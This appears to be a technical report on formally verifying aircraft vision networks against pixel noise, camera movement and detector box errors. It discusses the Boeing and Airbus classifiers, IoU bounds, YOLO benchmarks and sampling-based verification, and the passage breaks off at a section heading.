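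VGG-16's images are the closest in size to those of Boeing's network. Some of its 18 queries allow only one pixel to change, while others allow all 150,528 values to change. The single-pixel queries leave far more ReLUs stable, so the perfect score on VGG-16 doesn't mean Boeing's queries would now be easy. The benchmark's description gives no ε for the full-image queries, so we can't infer from the score how a current tool would do on Boeing's images at 0.001 or 0.01. Neither the Boeing nor the Airbus classifier is among the 2026 benchmarks.

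The last row of the table comes from a larger experiment that shows how much training affects verification time. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks with a method that rewards labels a verifier can prove stable, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, a network trained and tested at ε = 2/255 had 658 timeouts, and a wider one had 1,433. Networks of the same two designs trained and tested at 8/255 had only 134 and 132.

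A fourfold increase in ε thus came with far fewer timeouts, but training for the larger ε had also changed the networks. The method probably makes more ReLUs stable when it trains for larger perturbations. Accuracy also fell, from 84% of unaltered images labeled correctly by the standard-width network trained at 2/255 to 57% by the one trained at 8/255. A manufacturer could presumably make an aircraft classifier faster to verify in the same way, if it could accept the loss of accuracy.

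The share of queries counted as solved is also only reliable if the tools' proofs are correct. On 200 queries about vision transformers, a newer type of image network, α,β-CROWN proved 123 labels stable, while another tool, ACT, claimed to prove all 200. All of ACT's answers earned points because no other tool produced a counterexample. The proposers had already removed images for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining queries may therefore fail to expose verifiers that claim false proofs.

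### Verifying several images together

A test set contains many images, so another way to reduce computation is to share work between them. The simplest method is to find a box that contains several balls and prove that the label is stable throughout it. In the two-pixel network at ε = 0.04, the balls around (0.60, 0.40) and (0.58, 0.40) both fit into a box with x₁ from 0.54 to 0.64 and x₂ from 0.36 to 0.44. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.02 on the margin in this box, so one calculation proves both labels stable. The bound is looser than the 0.04 it gives for either ball alone because the box is wider than either ball.

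*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* develops this idea into a complete verifier. It groups balls for which the network computes similar values and tries to prove the whole group robust at once. If the proof fails, the verifier uses the failed attempt to find a ball that may be non-robust and examines it more closely, while reusing earlier results for the others. In tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, this was about twice as fast on average as verifying the balls one by one.

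Consecutive video frames can be hard to group at small ε, even though they tend to show the same object from almost the same place. A small movement of the aircraft can change a pixel at the edge of an object a lot. If that pixel differs by 0.1 between two frames, a box around both balls must be at least 0.1 wide there. At ε = 0.0001 each ball is only 0.0002 wide, so the box would be about 500 times wider at that pixel and would probably make many more ReLUs unstable. Grouping is more promising at larger ε, or for frames from a stationary aircraft.

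Competitions have so far measured tools one query at a time. Ladner and colleagues list a batch-processing mode as an idea for future years, and the file format they introduced in 2026 can describe a query that applies the same network to several inputs.

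## Does a small pixel perturbation represent what a landing camera meets?

A ball of small pixel changes covers faint sensor noise, but it leaves out most of the differences between one landing picture and the next. If the camera turns by one degree, a pixel on the edge of a runway marking can change by more than any ε in the Boeing and Airbus studies. Two of Boeing's values of ε may be too small for a camera to record.

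### Epsilon in grey levels

An ordinary digital picture stores each pixel value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring grey levels are 1/255 apart, or about 0.0039.

| ε | Study | ε in grey levels | Whole levels a value can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Boeing | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.001 | Boeing | 0.26 | 0 |
| 0.01 | Boeing | 2.6 | 2 |
| 0.05 | Airbus | 12.8 | 12 |
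| 0.2 | Airbus | 51 | 51 |

At 0.0001 and 0.001, the only 8-bit image in the ball is the original. On this reading, none of Venus's 26 proofs for Boeing's classifier covers any other 8-bit image, and no 8-bit camera could produce the two counterexamples at 0.001. At 0.01, each value can change by up to two levels, so the ball contains very many 8-bit images. But a solver's counterexample usually has values between the levels, and rounding them might restore the label. Kouvaros and colleagues don't report trying this rounding.

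The unstated pixel scale also matters, because common alternatives to 0 to 1 would make the balls even smaller. If the values ran from 0 to 255, an ε of 0.01 would be a hundredth of a grey level. Many image networks subtract a fixed mean from each value and divide by a fixed standard deviation. If that deviation were 0.25, an ε of 0.01 on the divided values would equal 0.0025 on the original 0 to 1 scale, or 0.64 grey levels. In both cases, all three of Boeing's balls would contain only one 8-bit picture.

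A network often receives values between the grey levels, because software has resized and normalised the picture first. Suppose each value is the average of 49 camera pixels. Changing one of those pixels by one grey level changes the average by 1/49 of a level, or about 0.00008 on a scale from 0 to 1, which fits within even the smallest ball. At ε = 0.001 the 49 pixels can change by up to 12 levels in total, and at ε = 0.01 by up to 124.

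Normalising has a similar effect only if the software uses each picture's own mean and spread, because changing one pixel then slightly shifts all the others. With fixed constants, each pixel value still has only 256 possibilities. Since the paper doesn't describe how Boeing produced its 255 by 255 pictures, the reply may well apply to them. A camera that records 12 bits per value would also help, because 0.001 is then about four levels.

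### What shrinking a picture does to noise

Airbus's pictures certainly went through resizing. The calculation below assumes that each new pixel is the average of a 7 by 7 block.

If the noise in the 49 pixels is independent, averaging them reduces its standard deviation by a factor of √49, or 7. Noise with a standard deviation of seven grey levels in the large picture therefore has a standard deviation of one level in the small one. An ε of 0.05 is almost 13 times that, so noise of this kind would practically never push the picture outside the ball. A uniform shift of seven levels is still seven levels in the small picture, because averaging does not reduce it.

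The ball would also contain some much rougher faults. Elboher and colleagues list impulse noise, which turns single pixels black or white. One such pixel changes the average of its block by at most 1/49, or 0.02, so the ball at 0.05 includes pictures with up to two of them in every block. When the network reads a picture at full size, one faulty pixel could change by up to 1, a hundred times the largest ε in the Boeing study.

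A proof at 0.05 on the small Airbus pictures would therefore cover a good deal of realistic sensor noise, along with many changes that aren't realistic. Averaging typically shrinks independent random changes of up to ε to about ε/12 but leaves the worst-case change at ε, so the worst case is even less like ordinary noise than it was before averaging.

The calculation depends on how the software shrinks the picture and on the noise being independent between pixels. If the software kept one pixel from each block and dropped the other 48, shrinking the picture would not reduce the noise. Real noise is not fully independent, partly because video compression processes neighbouring pixels together. Haze, shadows and changes in exposure affect whole areas, so averaging leaves them almost unchanged.

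### The argument over pixel balls

Suppose a white marking with the value 0.8 borders tarmac with the value 0.2, and the camera turns just enough to shift the picture by half a pixel. A pixel at the border then records half marking and half tarmac, so its value becomes 0.5, a change of 0.3 or about 77 grey levels. A ball that contained the shifted picture would need an ε of at least 0.3. It would also contain every picture made by changing each pixel by up to 0.3 in any pattern, and hardly any of those look like something a camera would record. Durand and colleagues argue that such a large ball gives bounds too loose to prove anything. The Airbus results are consistent with this, since Marabou proved only two labels stable at 0.2.

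Critics from computer security also object to small balls. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complain that most papers on defences study "abstract, toy games" unconnected to any specific threat. They sort attackers by what each may submit, from unnoticeable changes, through any change that preserves the content, to any input at all. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally, for example, isn't limited to a small ε. They can crop the video or re-film a screen, because viewers don't mind visible changes as long as they can follow the fight.

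The objection seems even stronger for an aircraft, where an attacker who could set every pixel value could presumably substitute a different picture. But Gilmer and colleagues direct it only at work that claims to improve security, and they accept other reasons for studying small perturbations. A manufacturer worried about accidents needs to know whether it can learn anything useful about ordinary operation by verifying the network over the ball.

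In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend robustness to small pixel perturbations as a minimum requirement. Such perturbations stay within an ℓp ball, the set of images within a fixed distance of the original, where ℓp is the general name for distances such as ℓ∞. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that critics call the ball both too weak, because real attackers don't stay within it, and too strong, because it lets an attacker control every input value. But a network that changes its answer when a person can see no difference is relying on something other than the object, however well it handles fog or rain.

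They also argue that the label should ideally stay the same in all pictures with the same meaning, but that no formula defines that set. A second network could judge whether two pictures mean the same, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, and the proof would then be worthless. Where a formula does exist, methods developed for pixel balls often also work. For instance, the rotated copies of a picture don't form a ball, but their angles form a simple range that a verifier can handle.

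Their most concrete argument is that accuracy can't fall below the share of test images that the network labels correctly and a verifier has proved robust, however someone perturbs the images within the ball. For the Airbus network at ε = 0.05, Marabou proved 235 of 1,342 test images robust, which guarantees an accuracy of at least 17.5% on the full set under the worst permitted noise. Marabou also found 325 counterexamples, and the network mislabels 197 images even without noise, so its worst-case accuracy is at most 61%, compared with 85.3% on unaltered images.

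The guarantee assumes that the true label is the same throughout each ball, and that images with different true labels differ by at least 2ε in some pixel. This may fail at the larger Airbus settings. If a person is 0.3 brighter than the tarmac, halving that contrast gives a picture within 0.2 of both the original and a picture of empty tarmac. No network can label that halfway picture both "person" and "negative", so no network can be robust at ε = 0.2 on both the original and the empty picture. If the person is less than 0.2 brighter, the ball around the original contains a picture without the person, for which changing the label would be correct. Elboher and colleagues don't report how much the objects contrast with their backgrounds, so some of their counterexamples at 0.2 may not be errors.

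Mangal and colleagues consider verification mainly useful when it also guides training, and call work that only checks finished networks "overly narrow". Both aircraft studies checked finished networks. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more sceptical about practical use and warn that the word "guaranteed" leads users to expect more security than current methods provide.

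If robustness to small pixel perturbations is a minimum requirement, a failure is more informative than a pass. A counterexample at 0.01 that survives rounding to grey levels would reveal a real defect in Boeing's classifier, while a proof at 0.0001 shows only that the network passes a very easy test. Kouvaros and colleagues call for richer properties, such as robustness to rotations and to changes in saturation or contrast. Airbus has tested contrast and brightness, and Durand and colleagues consider camera movements.

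### From a camera movement to pixel values

A camera's pose consists of its position and its three angles: roll, pitch and yaw. If everything in view lies on one plane, such as the ground, a change of pose determines exactly where each point of the old picture appears in the new one. This mapping between two views of a plane is a homography, which Durand and colleagues write as a 3 by 3 matrix:

H = K (R − t nᵀ/d) K⁻¹

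K contains the focal length f and the centre of the picture, R is the camera's rotation, and t is its change of position. The vector n is perpendicular to the plane, and d is the camera's distance from it. Multiplying H by (u, v, 1) and dividing the first two entries of the result by the third gives the new position of the pixel (u, v). The division produces perspective, which rotating or stretching a flat picture can't reproduce.

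The method works backwards from the new picture and calculates where each pixel's content was in the old one. For a yaw angle ψ and a pixel in column u, with the picture's centre at x_c, the old column is

u₀ = x_c + f · (f sin ψ + (u − x_c) cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − (u − x_c) sin ψ).

In the central column this reduces to x_c + f tan ψ. Bougacha and colleagues use a 60° field of view in a sample configuration. At that field of view, an image 32 pixels wide has a focal length of 27.7 pixels, so a 1° turn shifts the centre by 0.48 pixels, about the half pixel in the example above.

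The calculated position usually falls between pixels, so the method takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones. Each new pixel value then depends only on ψ, but its graph is curved, and verifiers need straight lines. Durand and colleagues split the range of ψ in two, sample the curve at several angles and fit a line below it in each part. A fitted line may still rise above the curve between two samples, which would make a proof based on it unsound.

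To prevent this, they calculate a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the gap between line and curve can change. If the line is too high by J(a) at angle a and by J(b) at angle b, then between them it is too high by at most

(J(a) + J(b))/2 + L(b − a)/2.

For example, if the two errors are 0.01 and 0.02, the samples are 0.1° apart and L is 0.2 per degree, the limit is 0.015 + 0.01 = 0.025. The program keeps dividing the intervals until it has found the largest error to within a set tolerance, then lowers the line by that amount. It finds upper lines in the same way. A modified version of Venus receives the lines for all pixels and searches for an angle that changes the label.

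Like the brightness layer in the Airbus study, this ties all the pixels to one number, but more loosely, because at any angle each pixel can lie anywhere between its lower and upper lines, independently of the others. In the tests on standard benchmarks the tolerance was 0.01, so each pixel can vary by about that much on either side of its true value, and by more where the curve bends. A proof remains valid because the lines enclose every real picture, but a counterexample may combine pixel values that no single camera angle would produce.

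### One degree and ten centimetres

Durand and colleagues applied the method to a network that decides whether a runway is visible, which could help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach or go around. They trained it on LARD, the predecessor of the dataset by Bougacha and colleagues, with every picture reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. A picture counted as positive if the runway covered more than 25 pixels and negative if it covered less than one, and they left out the rest. The network classified 594 of 656 test pictures correctly but missed 26 of the 187 visible runways.

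Among pictures that the network classified correctly, Venus certified only 16% for camera movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°. The network had been trained on much larger changes, including random rotations of up to 10°, random shifts and perspective distortions. A small network for handwritten digits did far better, with 76% of images certified for a yaw of up to 1°, 25% for 5° and none for 10°. A traffic-sign network had no images certified for any of the six kinds of movement, at up to 5° or 1 metre, although 178 of the queries timed out.

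For the runway network, the paper reports only the shares of pictures that were certified, not how many of the rest had counterexamples and how many were undecided. A real weakness to rotations is plausible, because a half-pixel shift changes sharp edges a lot.

The 10 cm result is harder to believe if it describes real movements. In the domain that Bougacha and colleagues define, the aircraft is at least 280 metres from the runway threshold. At that distance, with a 60° field of view, moving 10 cm sideways shifts the threshold by about a hundredth of a pixel in the image. A pixel on a border between brightness 0.8 and 0.2 would change by about 0.006, or one and a half grey levels. Ground closer to the camera shifts more, but such a movement still seems unlikely to change the label in five pictures out of six.

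If the runway test used the benchmarks' tolerance of 0.01, each pixel could vary independently by more than this effect of the movement. Many failures could then come from sensitivity to pixel noise. The calculation may instead have placed the camera much closer to the ground. The paper states neither the tolerance nor the camera height for these pictures, so the 16% is best read as the share that the method could certify.

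Both movements are tiny compared with those of an aircraft on approach. Bougacha and colleagues allow yaw angles of up to 24° to either side when the aircraft is more than 2,500 metres from the threshold, and 18.5° closer in. Pitch may range over 20°, and roll may reach 30° at the far end of the approach. An airliner approaching at 70 metres per second covers 10 cm in about one and a half milliseconds, and more than two metres between two frames of a 30-frame-per-second video. To cover one landing, proofs for small movements would have to join up across a very large number of poses, though Durand and colleagues propose dividing large ranges into small intervals, where the pixel curves are nearly straight.

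### Where the flat-scene assumption fails

The homography suits a runway well because a runway is nearly flat, but it treats vehicles and people as if they were painted on the ground. Suppose a taxiing aircraft's camera is 5 metres above the ground and a person 1.8 metres tall stands 50 metres away. The line of sight over the person's head meets the ground 78 metres away, so the homography moves the head as if it were a patch of ground at that distance. If the camera moves one metre sideways, the real head and feet both shift by 1.15°. In the calculated picture, the feet still shift by that amount but the head shifts by only 0.73°, so the person appears to lean.

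If an aircraft's tail fin is higher than the camera, the line of sight never reaches the ground. The calculation also can't reveal something that was hidden behind a vehicle before the camera moved. These errors shrink when the camera is high up and far away. For a vehicle 3 metres tall, seen from a height of 30 metres at a distance of 600 metres, the same sideways movement gives an error of about a hundredth of a degree. The assumption is therefore much safer on the approach than on a taxiway.

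Pure rotation is an exception, because a camera that turns on the spot keeps the same lines of sight, which makes the homography exact for objects of any shape. Researchers could therefore check the Boeing and Airbus classifiers against rotations without assuming a flat scene. On a real aircraft, though, a camera rarely turns on the spot. If it sits 15 metres ahead of the point around which the aircraft turns, a yaw of 1° also moves it 26 cm sideways. The Airbus classifier's pictures are also centred on the object. The component that centres them would cancel most of the shift from a small turn, and its own errors might matter more than the turn.

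Turning the camera also brings new scenery into view at the edge of the picture. The method has to fill in those pixels, for example by making them black or mirroring the nearby ones. For yaw angles of up to 2.5° on a CIFAR-10 network, Venus certified 34% of images when the edges were black and 42% when they were mirrored.

Neither a pixel ball nor a homography describes rain, fog or low sun. Bougacha and colleagues also restrict their dataset to optimal weather, partly because the virtual globes that supply many of its pictures can't simulate clouds, although the flight simulators they added can. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a statistical verifier that could use such simulators. The verifier treats operating conditions as adjustable parameters and concentrates its samples where they are most informative. It has worked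 on a simulated landing system. Sampling scales better than formal verification but, like any testing, gives no proof.

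## Can stability be verified when the network also draws boxes?

Verifiers can prove that a small network keeps its box in roughly the right place under slight pixel changes, but these proofs leave out part of what a working detector does. The Boeing and Airbus classifiers each label one object per picture. A detector also has to find the objects and draw a box around each one, so noise can also shift a box, remove it or add one where there is no object. For full-size detectors, researchers have used random sampling, which gives a weaker guarantee than a proof.

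### From one label to many boxes

YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a widely used family of detectors. A YOLO network outputs the same number of candidate boxes for every picture of a given size, however many objects the picture shows. Each candidate has a position, a width, a height, a confidence score and a probability for every class. Most candidates contain nothing of interest, and several usually surround the same object, so the detector needs two more steps to select its final boxes.

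A threshold removes all candidate boxes with low confidence. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicates. It keeps the most confident candidate, discards all others of the same class that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the most confident one left until it has kept or discarded every candidate.

The usual measure of overlap between two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If a 10 by 10 box moves 2 pixels sideways, the old and new boxes share 8 × 10 = 80 pixels and together cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120, so their IoU is 80/120, or about 0.67. For a box of width w that moves sideways by s, the IoU is (w − s)/(w + s), which drops to 0.5 when the box moves a third of its width.

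NMS can make the final box jump even when no candidate moves. Suppose candidate A lies 2 pixels to the right of the object's true 10 by 10 box and candidate B lies 5 pixels to the right. The IoU of A and B is 70/130, or 0.54. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses a common setting in which NMS discards a candidate if its IoU with a higher-confidence candidate is 0.45 or more, so NMS can keep only one of them. If A has a confidence of 0.71 and B has 0.70, NMS keeps A, whose IoU with the true box is 0.67. If noise lowers A's confidence to 0.69, NMS keeps B, whose IoU with the true box is 0.33.

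### Four kinds of failure

Raviv, Elboher and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Object Detection*, define a detector's failures by comparing its boxes with the true boxes and labels, known as the ground truth:

- **Wrong label:** the detector finds the object but assigns it to the wrong class.
- **Displaced box:** the IoU between the detector's box and the true box is below a set threshold, often 0.5.
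- **Missed object:** no box has both the right class and enough overlap with the object.
- **Invented object:** the detector draws a box where there is no such object.

These categories overlap. If the only box around a vehicle is badly displaced, the vehicle also counts as missed. Counting the boxes isn't enough, because one missed object and one invented object leave the total unchanged. The formal definition of an invented object requires the box's class to match none of the real objects, so it excludes an invented vehicle if the picture also contains a real one.

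Unlike local robustness for classifiers, these definitions depend on the true box, so a detector that always draws the same wrong box fails even without noise. The true box must be known for every image in the set. Noise and brightness changes don't move it, but turning the camera does, and the property has to account for that.

### Why separate coordinate ranges are too loose

*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) describes IBP IoU, a method for proving that a predicted box stays close enough to the true one. The method, also known as VerifIoU, was developed at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. An existing bound-propagation tool first calculates a range for each of the box's four coordinates over all permitted images. IBP IoU then calculates the lowest IoU with the true box that these ranges allow. If that value is at least 0.5, the box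 is stable.

The second step is hard for an ordinary verifier because IoU involves products and a division. Cohen and colleagues compare two methods. Vanilla IoU, the simpler one, applies interval arithmetic to each operation in the formula. Optimal IoU finds the exact minimum IoU for the given coordinate ranges.

For example, suppose the true box is 10 by 10, with its left edge at 0 and its right edge at 10, and noise can shift the predicted box sideways by up to 2 pixels without changing its size. The actual worst-case IoU is 0.67. The first step bounds each edge separately, with the left between −2 and 2 and the right between 8 and 12, so it loses the information that the edges move together.

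Optimal IoU uses the fact that the IoU falls whenever one edge moves away from its true position and the others stay put. The minimum must therefore occur where every edge is at one end of its range. With four uncertain edges there are 16 such boxes to check, but only two are uncertain here, which leaves four:

| Left edge | Right edge | IoU with the true box |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 8 | 80/120 = 0.67 |
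| 2 | 12 | 80/120 = 0.67 |
| −2 | 12 | 100/140 = 0.71 |
| 2 | 8 | 60/100 = 0.60 |

The lowest value, 0.60, belongs to a box only 6 pixels wide, which the network never draws. This bound is lower than the true worst case of 0.67, but it still proves the network's box stable at a threshold of 0.5.

Vanilla IoU loses more precision because it bounds the shared area and the predicted box's area separately, the first between 60 and 100 and the second between 60 and 140. The area of the union is 100 plus the predicted area minus the shared area, so its upper bound is 100 + 140 − 60 = 180, which gives a lower bound on IoU of 60/180, or 0.33. This combines the area of the widest box with the overlap of the narrowest one, which no single box can have, and the result is too low to prove stability at a threshold of 0.5.

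If the ranges are wide enough that the left and right edges could meet, the box could shrink to nothing, and Optimal IoU returns zero. "Optimal" therefore refers only to the second step, and the method as a whole is incomplete.

### Results for a runway box

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a network with three convolutional and three linear layers that draws a box round a runway. They used 40 synthetic LARD images of Reykjavík's domestic airport, taken in clear weather at 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles from the runway. At 256 by 256 pixels with three colour channels, each image has 196,608 values, almost the same as Boeing's 195,075. Going by the layer sizes, the network has about 918,000 ReLUs, roughly nine times as many as Boeing's classifier. Bound propagation can handle this many because it never splits ReLUs into cases.

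The table shows the share of boxes proved to keep an IoU of at least 0.5 with the tightest of the three bounding methods tried in the first step.

| Change | Largest change | Proved with Vanilla IoU | Proved with Optimal IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (ε) | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise (ε) | 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| Noise (ε) | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.006 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
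| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.02 | 32.0% | 58.8% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

Optimal IoU makes the biggest difference for noise, where it raises the share of boxes proved stable at 0.0004 from a quarter to nearly all. The bounds from the first step matter just as much. Plain interval arithmetic proved no boxes stable, and a mixture of intervals and linear bounds that takes less computation proved only 8.3% at 0.0004, even with Optimal IoU.

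The percentages can't all be out of 40 images, because some aren't multiples of 2.5%. The noise and brightness figures fit 36 images, and the contrast figures fit 97. Cohen and colleagues don't explain either number, but they may have reached 36 by excluding four images whose boxes were already too inaccurate without noise.

The experiments ran on a 20-core computer with 64 GB of memory. The paper shows running times only in a chart and describes the second step's time as negligible compared with the first's. Optimal IoU is slower than Vanilla IoU, but this hardly affects the total time.

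All these changes are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.0004 is about a tenth of a grey level, and the largest noise tested, 0.002, is about half a level. A brightness change of 0.004 is about one level. The boxes not proved stable may still be stable, because the method doesn't look for counterexamples.

Distance from the runway also affects the results. In one image from an approach sequence, a brightness change of only 0.002 lowered the bound on the IoU to 0.34, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that the network is unstable when the aircraft is too far away. This fits the IoU formula, because the same error in pixels lowers the IoU more for a smaller box. The true boxes cover between 70 and 706 pixels, so if they were square, their widths would range from about 8 to 27 pixels. A sideways error of 3 pixels would push the IoU of the smallest box below 0.5, while the largest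 would stay above 0.5 until the error reached almost 9 pixels. The researchers leave open at what distance, and with what IoU threshold, a detector ought to be stable.

The network also lacks most of the features that make a detector hard to verify. It always outputs four coordinates for exactly one box, with no confidence score, class or other candidates. It therefore can't miss a runway by drawing no box, or add a false second one. Cohen and colleagues leave NMS and YOLO to future work.

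### Building the overlap into the network

Raviv and colleagues wanted to reuse classifier verifiers with as few changes as possible. Their more successful method adds the IoU calculation to the end of the network as extra layers. Much of that calculation is maximums and minimums, which ReLUs can express. For instance, the left edge of the shared area is the larger of the two boxes' left edges, and max(a, b) equals a + ReLU(b − a). The width of the shared area is ReLU(right edge − left edge), which is zero if the boxes don't overlap horizontally.

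The extended network avoids division by outputting the shared area minus τ times the area of the union, where τ is the IoU threshold. The box overlaps enough if this output is positive. For the box that moved 2 pixels, with τ = 0.5, the output is 80 − 0.5 × 120 = 20. This condition, which the paper calls linear, is linear only in the areas. Each area is a width times a height, and both can vary, so the verifier still has to bound products. The paper uses α,β-CROWN, a verifier that accepts many nonlinear functions.

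In principle this can give tighter bounds than bounding each coordinate separately, because the verifier can account for all four coordinates depending on the same pixels. It can also return a counterexample, which IBP IoU can't.

For several objects, Raviv and colleagues add a variable for each pair of a predicted and a true box, equal to 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Every predicted box must match exactly one true box, and every true box exactly one predicted box, which rules out missed and invented objects. They replace the sudden step from 0 to 1 with a steep sigmoid and acknowledge that this makes the check incomplete. Their simpler condition, that at least one pair matches, contains a mistake as printed. It requires a sum of ReLU outputs to be at least zero, which is always true, when it should require the sum to be greater than zero. The program is probably correct on this point,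 since it found counterexamples.

They tested the extended network with the runway detector from Cohen and colleagues and a similar detector for handwritten digits. α,β-CROWN proved the boxes stable at noise of 0.0001 and found counterexamples at 0.01. The paper reports this pattern for all images in both datasets but gives no counts or times. The two studies' results for the runway network are consistent. Nearly all boxes are stable at 0.0004, and a change of at most two or three grey levels is enough to displace them. Nobody has reported how many boxes are stable between 0.0008 and 0.01.

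Their other method applies the verifier directly to the output of the unmodified network. They tried this on a medium-sized YOLOv5 with 46 million weights and biases, which recognises 80 kinds of object. To save memory, they shrank the photographs to 64 by 48 pixels. At noise of 0.01, the verifier found images in which the detector displaced a box, gave a wrong label, missed an object or detected one that wasn't there. All other attempts timed out. The paper's conclusion mentions proofs of robustness for YOLOv5, but its results contain only counterexamples.

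### The YOLO benchmark in the competitions

The yearly verification competition includes a benchmark that is closer to a real detector. Ladner and colleagues describe it as a modified YOLOv2 with a much smaller network for extracting image features. Each input image is 52 by 52 pixels with three colour channels, or 8,112 values. The detector divides the image into 13 by 13 cells and outputs five boxes per cell, or 845 candidates with 25 numbers each. Its developers trained it on adversarial examples.

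A query counts as robust if, for every permitted image, at least one candidate predicts the original object with confidence above a set threshold. The candidate can differ from image to image, which suits a detector because neighbouring cells often propose nearly identical boxes.

| Tool | Proved in 2025 (of 72) | Proved in 2026 (of 72) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 61 | 66 |
| Vibecheck | did not take part | 64 |
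| NeuralSAT | 52 | 64 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 50 |
| SuperSimple | did not take part | 8 |
| NNV | 71 | not listed |

The rules limit each benchmark to six hours, so the tools had at most five minutes per query on average. No tool found a counterexample in either year, so false proofs would not have lost a tool any points, as with the vision transformers. This makes NNV's 71 proofs in 2025 hard to trust. In the same competition, NNV claimed proofs for 190 of 200 CIFAR-100 queries, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's claims conflict with a counterexample. α,β-CROWN's 2026 result, 66 of 72, is probably the better guide.

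The property covers only part of what can go wrong. It applies to the network's raw output, before NMS, so candidate A in the earlier example would satisfy it even though NMS discards A and keeps the badly placed B. It also doesn't rule out invented objects, because extra boxes elsewhere in the picture don't affect it. How closely the successful box must fit the object is not specified in the benchmark's description.

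Two other benchmarks show what affects the difficulty of verification. In one, with "YOLO" in its name, only two input numbers vary, and four tools solved all 39 queries, with 11 proofs and 28 counterexamples. The other is a network from Collins Aerospace with 1.2 million inputs, about as many as a 640-by-640-pixel colour image has. Four tools found counterexamples for all six queries, so the benchmark doesn't test whether any tool could prove stability at this size. Ladner and colleagues don't describe the network's task.

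### Sampling a full-size detector

A standard YOLO network takes a 640 by 640 pixel image as input, which has 1,228,800 values, about 150 times as many as the input to the competition's version. Liu and colleagues say that exact verification is infeasible at this scale and that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 GB of memory, over 200 times the memory of the graphics processor that α,β-CROWN used in the 2026 competition. They also say that existing exact methods for detectors handle only two or three convolutional and two or three linear layers. That description fits the runway network, but the competition's YOLO network is more complex, with residual connections and sigmoids. None of these exact results is a proof for a full-size YOLO network with NMS.

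Liu and colleagues therefore replace the hardest part of the proof with sampling. Their three-part method, Object Detection Probabilistic Verification (ODPV), checks whether an object disappears, meaning that no final box has the right class and enough overlap.

The first part estimates the range of every number in the network's output. ODPV runs the network on 30,000 random images from the ball and records how far each output moves from its original value. It then takes 5,000 new images and finds the smallest factor that scales all these ranges to cover the new outputs. This second round determines only one number, so it doesn't need more samples when the network has more outputs. The paper estimates that a more direct sampling method would need over 11 million samples for the same guarantee.

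The second part checks NMS exactly over all outputs within the estimated ranges. It looks for a candidate that always has the right class, enough confidence and enough overlap with the true box. It also checks that no badly placed box of the same class could displace this candidate, as B displaced A in the example. If such a candidate exists, NMS must keep either that candidate or another well-placed box. ODPV passes these conditions to Gurobi as an integer program with products of variables.

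If the second part finds an output for which the object disappears, the third part estimates from further samples whether the network comes close to producing that output. If it doesn't, ODPV removes the region around the output and repeats the second part. If it does, or if ODPV reaches its limit on repetitions, ODPV returns "unsafe", which does not prove that a counterexample exists.

With 37,000 samples in total, a "safe" verdict means, with at least 98% confidence, that a random image from the ball has at most a 2% chance of losing the object. Liu and colleagues tested eight YOLO networks on 100 photographs with more than 520 objects, at ε = 1/255 and 2/255 (one and two grey levels). Average running times were between 43 and 147, presumably in seconds. To check the verdicts, they applied a million random perturbations, and at least 98.6% of the detections that ODPV had marked safe remained.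 They didn't use larger ε because counterexamples then appeared after very few samples.

### What a 98% guarantee leaves open

A proof rules out every counterexample in the ball, but ODPV can return "safe" when up to one random image in fifty is a counterexample. If each frame of a 30 fps video had independent noise of this kind, a detector at that limit would lose the object about once every 1.7 seconds. The true rate may be much lower, but a "safe" verdict doesn't show this.

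The guarantee also depends on how the noise is distributed. In the main experiments, every pixel value varies uniformly and independently, and such noise usually has far less effect than the worst case. ODPV can use any distribution it can sample from, and Liu and colleagues also tried Gaussian noise and noise that turns single pixels black or white. They acknowledge that having to assume a distribution is a limitation.

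The paper's comparison with an adversarial attack suggests that this matters in practice. For the largest YOLO11 network at one grey level, the minimum IoU that ODPV certified differed from the lowest IoU the attack reached by 0.49 on average. The paper uses the size of this gap to measure accuracy and doesn't give its direction. But the published error rates imply that ODPV classified about 70% of the detections as safe, which requires a certified IoU of at least 0.5. The simplest explanation is that the attack often pushed the IoU far below the certified minimum. This wouldn't contradict the guarantee, because the attack searches for the rare images that random sampling misses.

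ODPV may also be useful for exact verification of small detectors, because its NMS check works with output ranges from any source. If a bound-propagation tool supplied ranges guaranteed to contain every output, a "safe" verdict from that check would be a proof that covers NMS. The check would succeed only if the bounds were tight enough.

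## What changes when the network locates the runway?

When a network locates the runway, it outputs coordinates instead of a label, and the aircraft's computed position depends on all of them. In 2023, Kouvaros and colleagues tested a Boeing network that marks 16 points on a runway and could not prove any of 20 images robust to noise of 0.001. Their test counts a one-pixel shift in any point as a failure, which is stricter than a landing requires. Other studies check all the points together or try to verify the landing itself, but the landing studies so far rely on very simple images or inexact camera models.

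### From 16 points to a position

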